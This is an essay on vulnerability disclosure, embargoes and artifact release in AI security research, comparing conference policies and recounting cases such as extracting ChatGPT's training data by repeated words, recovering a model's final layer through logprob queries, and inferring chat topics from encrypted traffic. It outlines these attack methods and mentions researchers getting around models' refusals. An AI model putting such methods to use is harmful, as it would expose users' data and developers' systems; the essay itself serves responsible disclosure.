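| USENIX Security 2026 | Disclose as soon as you find the vulnerability | Submission, unless the authors justify a delay | Rejection |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Disclose, preferably before submission | Rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Rejection |
| CCS 2026 | Follow the USENIX 2026 policy | As for USENIX 2026 | Rejection |
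| NeurIPS 2026 | Follow the system owner's procedures | None | Rejection in extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | None of its own; refers to the NeurIPS code | None | None specific to disclosure |

### When the owner sets the procedure

NeurIPS in effect lets each company decide what a researcher owes it. This is sensible when the company has a good procedure, since its staff know best where a report should go. But many of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no channel for reports. An author who attacks one of these vendors' models has no procedure to follow, so arguably complies with the NeurIPS code by doing nothing. Developers often don't accept reports of jailbreaks, which leaves an author who jailbreaks their models in the same position.

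A company's procedure can also be too strict, for example by requiring researchers to stay silent until the company has finished a fix, however long that takes. USENIX and IEEE S&P require authors to warn the company, but don't require them to obey it. Read literally, the NeurIPS sentence would let the company decide when, or even whether, the authors could publish. NeurIPS probably didn't intend this, because in the same code it asks authors to provide what others need to reproduce their results.

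Even a researcher willing to report a vulnerability may have trouble finding the right person to tell. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how a team reported jailbreaks to three companies. The team wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, received no meaningful feedback, and found no other channel for jailbreaks. They then sent a detailed report to individual Anthropic safety researchers, whose email addresses they found in the company's published papers, and the researchers promised to circulate it. OpenAI had a form for such reports, and its support staff thanked the team and passed the findings on. The team reported to Google twice in one day through Gemini's built-in reporting function, and the paper mentions no reply.

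This is one team's account, and a few weeks is not a long time for a large company. But Piao and colleagues had counted Anthropic among the vendors that encourage reports about AI, so a welcoming policy evidently doesn't guarantee a prompt answer. The USENIX rule would not have got the team a faster reply, but it would have required them to describe the outcome in their paper, as they did anyway. Over time, such descriptions could show which companies respond.

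### The Menlo Report and the ethics committees

University ethics boards are poorly placed to enforce a duty to warn because they exist mainly to protect the people who take part in a study, such as patients in a drug trial. A security researcher may have no participants and still harm thousands of people by publishing a way to break into their phones.

The *Menlo Report*, which Michael Bailey and colleagues published in 2012, was meant to fill this gap by adapting the principles of an older American report on biomedical research to computing. Under its principles, researchers should respect persons, for example by asking for their consent; weigh harms against benefits, which the report calls beneficence; treat people justly; and respect the law and the public interest. The duty to warn follows most easily from beneficence, since a private report takes a researcher little effort and may protect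 many users.

Security conferences took a while to adopt these ideas. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) traced the process at USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS. They read 99 calls for papers, some from as far back as 1998, along with 12 messages from program chairs and 37 review forms. They searched the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms related to ethics. They also interviewed 10 senior researchers, most of whom had chaired programs or ethics committees, and 10 junior ones.

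USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention research ethics in its call for papers, with a single sentence in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. None mentioned the *Menlo Report* until IEEE S&P did in 2022, a decade after it came out. Some interviewees found the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time. Researchers in the 2000s had been arguing about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and not replaced it, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, although conferences still recommend it.

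As the calls for papers changed, more papers mentioned ethics. Terms related to ethics were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences, from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. Hantke and colleagues caution that the growth may partly come from an increase in studies of human users, in which authors have long discussed ethics. The search also counted any mention of an ethics board, so the figure is weak evidence of how many authors had warned a company.

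Interviewees often traced the ethics committees to the "Hypocrite Commits" affair. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent code changes that deliberately contained vulnerabilities to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system. They did this to test whether such changes could be accepted, and they did not ask the volunteers for consent. During peer review, the researchers consulted the university's ethics board, which decided that the work was not research on human subjects. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 symposium, but the researchers withdrew it after the Linux community objected.

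IEEE S&P and USENIX Security both set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. CCS leaves ethical questions to its track chairs. Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned the Linux paper as a reason for the greater attention to ethics, though one senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change that was already under way. Conferences had also become too big for a program committee to discuss every submission in one room.

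The committees read only the papers that reviewers flag. One or two committee members examine each flagged paper and question the authors through the conference's website. They then make a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. The chairs sometimes publish a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. Interviewees saw a missing disclosure as one of the easier problems to handle because, unlike the missing consent of the Linux volunteers, it can still be fixed during the review, when the authors can write to the company.

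NeurIPS handles flagged papers in much the same way. Its ethics reviewers comment on them, the authors can respond, and only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. In their 2026 call for ethics reviewers, the organizers describe the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When NeurIPS has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

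The bigger difference is in what reviewers can check. An IEEE S&P reviewer can look in the paper for an account of who has been told about the vulnerability, and can object if it is missing. A NeurIPS reviewer has to know about one sentence in a long code of ethics, then find out whether the company has a procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. NeurIPS also scheduled its main ethics review late, for July 6 to 20, about two months after authors had submitted their abstracts. By then, many authors would have put their papers online, so a warning prompted by the review would have reached the developer after publication.

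### Do the rules produce box-ticking?

USENIX made a discussion of ethics mandatory for its 2025 symposium and gave authors an extra page for it and for a statement about sharing their materials. Many authors missed the change, and Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the ethics section. Most of the rejected authors had probably done nothing unethical.

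One program chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Interviewees often complained that authors would treat the section as a formality. Two junior researchers admitted to copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the text. A senior researcher compared the requirement to strict password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Others thought there was little to discuss in a paper on cryptographic theory, and two interviewees doubted that the effort was worthwhile when so few submissions had ever raised serious concerns.

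Supporters replied that the worst problems come from authors who don't realize that ethics applies to their work, and that these authors would leave out an optional section. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought about ethics more for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. Authors whose work raises no ethical questions can explain why in a sentence or two. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section mandatory but letting authors exempt themselves after answering four questions about who might be affected, how, what they did to limit harm, and why they went ahead.

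The interviewees had volunteered to talk about ethics for about an hour, which suggests that they cared about it more than most of their colleagues do. Even so, the complaint about box-ticking seems fair for general essays on ethics, since anyone can paste in a paragraph about weighing harms and benefits. It is weaker against a duty to warn, because an author who names a company and describes its response has made a claim that the company can contradict. An author could still abuse the duty by sending a vague email to a general support address the night before the deadline, but a reviewer could at least see from the dates that the company had no time to respond.

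Interviewees were also more comfortable with rules about disclosure than with rules about ethics in general. One called disclosure the area where the community has the most experience. Interviewees still wanted some flexibility, because some vendors had broken earlier agreements about timing and hardware makers can take years to change a product.

For its 2027 symposium, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. The organizers expect most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, which would leave more time for papers with new or substantial risks. They can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

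The change also affects the duty to warn, because USENIX had put its disclosure rule in the 2026 ethics guidelines. The preliminary call for 2027 only encourages authors to consult those guidelines. A reviewer could still object that the authors had told nobody about a vulnerability, but could no longer cite a firm rule in the call. IEEE S&P therefore has the more definite disclosure requirement for 2027.

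### How often researchers report a warning

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the four security conferences in 2024 and found that 257, or 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The other 78% didn't necessarily break a rule. Most of the papers without any discussion of ethics offered proofs, designs or methods for finding vulnerabilities, and had no particular weakness to report. Measuring compliance would require counting only the papers that revealed a new vulnerability in somebody's product.

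Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for attack papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The closest is a survey by Lent and colleagues of 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology. The papers date from 2019 to 2024 and come from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, a field that overlaps heavily with machine learning. Lent and colleagues checked each paper for any sign that its authors had contacted a company and found none. 41 of the papers did not discuss ethics at all.

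This result overstates how often researchers neglected to warn developers. Some of the papers are about defenses. Many of the attacks were on small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was nobody to warn, or on older public models such as Google's BERT. Some authors may also have written to a company without mentioning it in the paper. But the papers on attacks against commercial models from companies such as OpenAI didn't mention a warning either.

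Happe and Cito found a similar lack of reporting when they reviewed 54 papers, from 2023 to 2026, about AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are trial break-ins to find weak points in a computer system. Commercial models often refuse to help with break-ins. In nine of the papers, the researchers deliberately got around these refusals, and none of them reported this to the model's developer. Only one of the 54 papers described a new software vulnerability, and in that case the researchers did tell the vendor. One case doesn't prove much, but it fits the idea that researchers think to disclose software bugs but not ways around a model's refusals. Three other teams wrote to a developer about dangerous abilities they had seen in its model.

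Some ML researchers have warned developers even though no strict rule required it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreaks that lets researchers compare attacks and defenses on equal terms. Its creators shared the jailbreaks and their results with leading AI companies before releasing them. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its team contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026, before submitting the paper, and cites security ethics guidelines as the reason. Discussions with the companies were still going on at submission.

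Other researchers have decided that a warning would be pointless. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports on jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that presented a request as, for example, part of an academic exercise or a simulation. The researcher notified none of the companies, reasoning that these tricks were already well known and not specific to any one model, but did leave the exact prompts out of the paper.

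That is a reasonable argument for not delaying publication, because the companies already knew about the general method, but it is a less convincing reason not to write to them. A developer that knows about a type of jailbreak may not know which wordings get past its latest model, and could use the examples in training. The researcher offered to share the withheld material with other researchers on request, and could have sent it to the three companies too.

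## Embargoes and the timing of publication

A researcher who has warned the developer still has to decide when to publish. An embargo is a period during which the people who know about a finding agree to keep it from the public. The term covers the time a vendor gets to fix a flaw, a conference's hold on an accepted paper, and a delay that researchers impose on themselves.

### Repair windows, conference holds and self-imposed delays

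Vendors commonly get 90 days to fix a vulnerability. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, publishes the details after 90 days even if the vendor has no fix. If the fix comes sooner, the team allows another 30 days for users to install it. Willis (2025) announced a Project Zero trial in which the team also posts a notice about a week after reporting a vulnerability to the vendor. The notice gives the vendor, the product and the deadline. If the photo site were the vendor, its users would learn that it had a problem, but not that changing a digit opens other people's albums.

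A conference embargo follows the conference's calendar, regardless of when the vulnerability is fixed. For its 2027 symposium, USENIX will post papers from the first reviewing cycle online after authors submit their final versions on January 14. If authors request an embargo, USENIX will wait until the symposium opens on August 11, when it will also release the second-cycle papers. The embargo applies only to USENIX's copy, so authors can still post the paper elsewhere.

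Researchers sometimes set their own publication delay because nobody else has set one. *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that gathers attacks on language models from online communities, describes reporting the most serious ones to vendors within 48 hours and then waiting 90 days. The team behind the cipher jailbreaks from the previous section also held back its findings to give the companies time. Its paper, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, calls such attacks "inherently complex to fix".

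Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint as soon as the paper is ready. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a preprint about a jailbreak for models that handle both images and text, openly defends this practice. It covers only three models and 100 prompts, and argues that the field gains more from an early report with reproducible code than from a fuller study six months later. That is a good reason not to spend six months on a larger experiment, but a weaker reason to publish before the developer has had time to fix the vulnerability, because researchers can keep experimenting in the meantime.

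Security conferences also allow preprints during review, so a security researcher who waits does so for the sake of the vendor and its users.

Some researchers set an embargo but publish a partial account before it ends. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) is about systems that AI agents use to buy and sell things. Its researchers notified three organizations on July 6, 2026 and set an embargo until October 4. They posted a preprint in July anyway, but left out the working attacks and the exact locations of the vulnerabilities in the code. This gave their work a public date without giving attackers a finished tool. Google's reward program declined the reports about its product, and the other two organizations had not yet replied.

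### The case for waiting

The argument for an embargo has four premises: a fix is possible, it will arrive before the embargo ends, it will reach everyone at risk, and few other people will find the flaw in the meantime. If all four are true, attackers read about the flaw only after they can no longer exploit it. The photo site easily satisfies these premises, because one programmer can add the missing check and protect every visitor at once.

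AI models meet these conditions less reliably. Much depends on whether the model runs only on the developer's servers or anyone can download it, and on whether the attack transfers, meaning it also works on other developers' models.

| Premise | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Attack that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix is possible | Often a partial one | Often a partial one, in a new version | Rarely by one developer alone |
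| It arrives in time | A filter may, retraining may not | Only if somebody maintains the model | Only if the slowest developer is quick |
| It reaches everyone at risk | Mostly | Not people who rely on old copies | Only customers of developers who act |
| Few others find the flaw | Uncertain | Less likely, since anyone can study the parameters | Least likely, since people can find it on any of the models |

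Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explain in *Securing AI*, a Georgetown University policy brief, that repairing a model is harder than patching software because a model rarely has one faulty place to correct, and a partial repair can make the whole model worse. They describe a competition to protect image classifiers against small alterations to pictures. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time.

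A repair can also create a new weakness. In one of Lohn and Hoffman's examples, a defense stops attackers from altering an image to hide a tank but helps them make a tank appear where there is none. A developer who understands this might sensibly leave the model unchanged. Lohn and Hoffman therefore call many ML systems inherently vulnerable and compare them to old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. People who keep using such a system accept a risk, so they need to know about it.

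The case for secrecy is weaker when no fix is coming. The British government has a policy of not disclosing vulnerabilities in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one hole in such software does no good. Lohn and Hoffman worry that the same reasoning would leave users of ML systems unaware of their risks. They would prefer researchers to warn users as well as vendors. For example, someone who hears that a face lock is easy to fool can switch it off without waiting for the manufacturer.

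They also thought it fairly safe to publish working attacks on ML systems, because these often failed outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher has to fool the camera in every frame, from every angle. That view was reasonable in early 2022, but it does not apply well to chatbots, because an attack on one is usually text and the attacker can keep trying until it works.

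Even when a fix is possible, 90 days may not be long enough. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that gives software vendors 120 days. Among the cases that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. More than half of those fixes would have missed a 90-day deadline, although vendors might have worked faster under one.

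The developer of a hosted model can add a filter quickly, but retraining is slow and expensive. Lohn and Hoffman recount that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, one of its early language models, and decided that retraining was not worth the estimated $4.6 million. If an attack transfers to six developers' models, the researcher has to choose between waiting for the slowest developer and publishing while some models are still exposed.

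Fixes reach users most easily when the developer hosts the model. Users of ordinary software have to install an update, and Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. When a developer changes a model on its own servers, every customer gets the new version without doing anything, unless another company also hosts a copy.

Embargoes help least with open-weight models, because they don't prevent misuse by people who already have the model. Suppose the maker of a downloadable homework tutor releases a version that resists a jailbreak. A school that runs the tutor can install the new version, but a pupil with a copy of the old one can keep jailbreaking it. An embargo can still help the school by giving it time to update before the flaw is published, for example if the flaw would let strangers read pupils' essays.

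### How likely is someone else to find it?

An embargo loses much of its value if an attacker discovers the flaw independently. If other people find a flaw at a steady average rate of λ times a month, the chance that at least one of them finds it within t months is 1 − exp(−λt). At a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance over a three-month embargo is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%.

The rate of rediscovery may be much higher when an attack transfers between models. If a jailbreak works on five developers' models, and the people testing each model find it independently at a rate of 0.1 a month, the combined rate is 0.5 a month and the chance that someone finds it within three months rises to 78%. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured the rate for attacks on models. For ordinary software, Lbath and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that other people rediscover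 about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year, or roughly 0.005 a month for each vulnerability.

| Rate of discovery by others | After one month | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 a month (RAND's estimate for software) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0.1 a month | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.5 a month | 39% | 78% | 95% |

Waiting can still be worthwhile when the chance of rediscovery is 78%, because the other finder may be an honest researcher and may find the flaw only near the end of the embargo. At a rediscovery rate of 0.5 a month, somebody else would know about the flaw for an average of 43 of the 90 days. At 0.1 a month, the average falls to 12 days. Publishing immediately would let attackers know about the flaw for all 90 days.

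But users who don't know about a flaw can't decide to switch off a feature or stop typing medical details into a chatbot. Secrecy denies them that choice for the whole 90 days, however fast other people find the flaw. Faster discovery by others makes secrecy less protective without reducing this harm, so it favors a shorter window or an early notice like Project Zero's. If no fix is coming, waiting only delays when every attacker learns of the flaw.

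The formula also assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful. Thousands of people try to break a new model in its first few weeks, so the rate is probably highest then and falls later. If a researcher finds a jailbreak on the day a model is released, someone else will probably find it sooner than the formula predicts.

### Training data from ChatGPT, 2023

On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr was working on another paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt made it repeat a word over and over. His team did not understand why until July 31, when they found that long passages of the output matched a public collection of training text. The model had stopped responding like a chatbot and was reciting text it had memorized, including a real person's email address and phone number. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues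 recovered more than 10,000 memorized examples for about $200.

The team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the makers of the public models they had studied. Waiting for OpenAI was reasonable because, as far as they knew, the attack was specific to one hosted model, which OpenAI could change for everyone.

In early August, before OpenAI had heard from the team, several other people independently found the same trick, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. None of them realized that the strange output was training data. An attacker who read the posts would have learned the method but not why it mattered, so the embargo still kept useful information from attackers.

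OpenAI had blocked the attack by the time the paper came out. When reporters tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused the request. The fix may not have reached every copy of the model. The attack still seemed to work when a reporter for The Decoder tried it on a version of GPT-3.5 hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a web page about the work, distinguishes an exploit, one way of attacking, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. Blocking prompts that repeat a word stops the exploit, but the model has still memorized its training data, and a quite different prompt might extract it. A 90-day repair window was long enough to block a prompt but probably not to train a new model that memorized less.

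### One layer of a production model, 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of commercial models by sending them ordinary paid queries. A language model computes a list of h numbers that represents the text so far. The final layer multiplies this list by a large table of parameters to get a score for every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h basic patterns, whatever the prompt. Because h is only a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, the scores can't vary freely.

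An attacker who collects somewhat more than h lists of scores can count the patterns to find h, a measure of the model's size. The same calculation recovers W, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google did not show customers the full list of scores, but they let customers see the probabilities of the most likely words and boost chosen words. An attacker could combine these two features to work out the rest of the scores. The team extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time, would cost about $2,000.

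According to the timeline on its web page, the team had known the basic method since 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. The team built a working attack in November. In December, it notified every vulnerable service it knew of, along with several popular services that were not vulnerable. Google made changes after 90 days, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the paper appeared on March 11. At OpenAI's request, the team left out the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo and deleted the data.

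This disclosure fits the argument for an embargo better than the ChatGPT one. The companies could limit the attack by changing their services' settings, without retraining anything, and the change reached all their customers at once. However, other researchers had found the same weakness independently. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren (2024) described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* on March 14, three days after the first paper came out. They might have published first if the embargo had lasted another week, unless the first paper prompted them to post.

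The two teams also disagreed about whether the leak needed fixing. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies need not change their practices, because customers can use the leak to check whether a company has replaced one model with another without telling them. Researchers who hold that view have little reason to delay publication until the leak is fixed.

OpenAI and Google both restricted queries that use the two features together. This made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible, and any model with the same design still has the mathematical property that the attack relies on. Anthropic had never let customers boost chosen words, so its models were not vulnerable. Related leaks have continued. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) used just 20 of the probabilities that a service returns to infer how precisely a model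 stores its numbers.

### Topics of encrypted chats, 2025

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a weakness that many companies' chatbots shared. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each batch, which vary with the subject. Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi, could use them to guess what a person was asking about.

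To test this, the two Microsoft researchers sent 28 models questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds apart from the encrypted traffic. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, an eavesdropper could pick out between 5% and 20% of those conversations for 17 of the models, with no false alarms. A government looking for people who ask about banned subjects would not need to catch all of them.

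The researchers contacted the companies in June 2025 and published in November. By then, four companies had made changes, while others had declined or not replied. The researchers also tested three protections: adding random padding, sending words in larger batches, and injecting fake packets. All three made the attack less accurate without stopping it.

By November, a longer embargo would have protected customers of the four companies while those companies improved their defenses, but it would have done little for customers of a company that had already declined to act. Publication helped those customers more, because they could then move sensitive conversations to another service or network. Ending the embargo separately for each company would not have helped, because an account of how one service leaked would have shown attackers how to try the same attack on the others.

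### Shorter windows for flaws that AI finds

AI models now find ordinary software vulnerabilities in large numbers, which makes it more likely that two people will find the same one. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few records list the tool used to find the vulnerability, so they could not work out how much of the rise was due to AI.

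Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public, presumably because anyone with a similar model could find it too. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks of each other. Attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

Anthropic has responded by shortening the 90-day window it gives vendors for vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in their software. For reports made on or after January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the window to 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest. Vendors that are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, the target is seven days. The policy does not cover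 reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic about its own products, so it sets no waiting period for someone with a new Claude jailbreak.

Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. That delay may protect users less than it once did, because attackers can study the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected partners, turned public patches into working browser attacks within hours. But they did not find that real attacks had sped up. In the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, the median time from a vulnerability's CVE record to its listing has been two to five days every year since 2022.

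Google kept Project Zero's longer window, 90 days for a fix and 30 for installing it, when it began the 2025 trial of early notices. The notices also apply to Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. With early notices, users learn of a vulnerability sooner and vendors have as much time as before, but attackers also learn which product to examine. That is a bigger concern if attackers can have a model search the product for them.

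Shorter windows make sense if rediscovery is getting faster, but people are not repairing software any faster. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the vulnerabilities, or 12%, had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). Many of these projects depend on a few volunteers. The method of reporting may also matter, since Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed the vulnerabilities in 25% of the reports an outside firm had reviewed, but in only 5% of those Anthropic sent directly.

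Anthropic may struggle to meet its own publication deadlines. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without being published and that another 168 would reach it within a month. If the limit were 30 days and flaws were fixed at the same rate, Anthropic would more often have to choose between publishing details of an unpatched flaw and missing its deadline.

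## Releasing code, prompts and weights

When an embargo ends, researchers still have to decide how much to publish besides the paper. A paper's artifacts are the code, data, prompts and model parameters behind it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, counts code, attack prompts, test cases and scoring scripts as artifacts. Researchers may also have transcripts of the model's answers, and the altered weights (parameters) of a model they have retrained.

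### What each artifact gives a reader

Suppose some researchers write a program to find prompts that make the homework tutor reveal its answer key. The program tries a prompt, checks the tutor's reply, changes a few words and tries again. It finds 300 prompts that work. The researchers also retrain a downloadable copy of the tutor until it gives the answers to anyone who asks.

| Artifact | Someone checking the result can | Someone misusing it can |
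|---|---|---|
| Search code | Measure how often the attack works, and try it on other models | Find new prompts after the developer blocks the old ones |
| Successful prompts | Send them to the same model and compare the answers | Paste them into the tutor, with no skill at all |
| Transcripts | See whether the answers deserved to count as successes | Copy both the prompts and the answers |
| Altered weights | Test the retrained model without repeating the training | Run a model that no longer refuses |

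Attack prompts are the easiest part of a release to misuse, but they may stop working on a hosted model within days of the developer seeing them. The code used to find them stays useful for longer, to both attackers and researchers.

Transcripts let readers check whether the answers counted as successes really were. A careless scoring script might record a success when the tutor mentions the key to question four without revealing the answer. A leaked answer key does little damage, but if researchers get a model to produce something dangerous, the transcript contains it. Altered weights are the hardest release to reverse because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

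### What the conferences require

| Conference | Must authors share artifacts? | May they withhold a dangerous one? |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Yes, if the artifacts can be public | Yes, with an explanation |
| CCS 2026 | Yes, whenever legally, ethically and practically possible | Yes, with a convincing explanation |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | No, but the organizers strongly encourage it | Yes |
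| NeurIPS | No, if readers get enough information to reproduce the results | Yes, and risky models need safeguards |

USENIX requires every submission to include an open science appendix that lists the artifacts and how to get them, or explains why the authors can't provide them. Authors have three days after the deadline to upload everything and can't change it afterwards. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish an artifact, but still wants reviewers to see it if at all possible.

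Reviewers can overrule authors who consider an artifact too risky to release. In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX gave zero-day exploits, which are attacks on weaknesses that the vendor has had no chance to fix, as an example of something authors might withhold. If the reviewers disagreed with the justification, the authors had to provide the artifact or have the paper rejected.

CCS also requires an open science appendix. It accepts several reasons for withholding an artifact, including the risk to deployed systems if attack methods are released too early. It rejects papers without review if their links lead to empty folders, and it may ban reviewers who use an artifact for anything except judging the paper.

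Artifact evaluation is optional at IEEE S&P. The committee can evaluate an exploit under embargo, but not an artifact that its authors never intend to release. Researchers who plan to keep their jailbreak prompts private therefore can't earn any of the conference's badges, which certify that an artifact is available, works or reproduces the paper's results. At USENIX in 2026, they could still apply for the last two badges.

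The NeurIPS code of ethics asks for enough information to reproduce the results, which "can include" code, data and weights. It also asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must agree to. The two requests conflict when the result is itself a risky model, such as the retrained tutor, and the code of ethics doesn't specify which takes priority.

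Security researchers are more likely than machine learning researchers to wait before publishing, but they are not more closed in every way. USENIX and CCS now require more material from authors than NeurIPS does. Security researchers also have a long tradition of publishing attacks in detail, while the companies that build the leading models keep much of their own work secret.

### How often the released code works

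A few years ago, it was more accurate to call security the more closed of the two fields. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning, from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found code for 298, or 40%. About 90% of the papers whose data was not shared gave no reason, an omission that USENIX and CCS would no longer accept.

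The team then tried to run all the code, allowing an hour to get each program working and ten hours to train a model. They couldn't get 56% of the programs to run. For 20% of the programs, they reproduced the published result, which they defined as coming within 5% of the published figure. That is 59 of the original 744 papers, or 8%, although with more time they would probably have got a few more to work.

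In 2020, USENIX introduced a committee to evaluate artifacts. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in the availability of code across the four conferences after that year (p = 0.068). *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites them as showing that such committees didn't improve how well the code worked either. But Olszewski and colleagues had too few cases to test that, and they noticed that code the committee had evaluated seemed to work more often.

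Making authors share their artifacts seems to have had a larger effect. The *Security Conferences* table in *ReproDB*, a database covering 13 security and systems conferences, lists 142 evaluated artifacts for USENIX in 2024 and 394 in 2025, when sharing was mandatory. Evaluators reproduced the results of 99 artifacts in 2024 (70%) and 150 in 2025 (38%). The proportion probably fell because the reproduction check was still optional and many of the additional authors didn't ask for it. *ReproDB* also found that open science policies did the most to increase participation.

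A badge does not guarantee that other researchers can build on the code. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* covers 97 artifacts that received the highest badge at two smaller security conferences. Many were harder to reuse than they should have been, according to ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse*.

Machine learning papers have similar problems. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent found released code for 87 papers, but it could locate the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers. It also reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code. ML researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged only 1.7% to be wrong.

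In July 2026 SAI, a company that checks research, tried to reproduce all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks that year. Only 104 had public code, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight. The report counts these out of 105 completed attempts, whereas 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts them out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.

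Four of the ICML papers depended on models that had since gone offline, so nobody can reproduce those results. Attacks on hosted models are especially affected, because developers change or withdraw these models without keeping the old version for researchers. Even complete search code then does little to help researchers check the original result, and the transcripts may be the only evidence left.

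A larger effort, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, had somewhat better results. It invited volunteers to check the conference's papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. They also disputed at least one claim in 23%, but later reviews found some of these objections mistaken.

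NeurIPS has responded to interest in such checks by giving reproducibility research its own track in 2026. The MLRC (2026), an annual challenge for people who test published results, accepted 16 papers for the track.

### GPT-2 and the comparison with software

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, but held back the weights of the larger versions. It worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It planned to release the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security.

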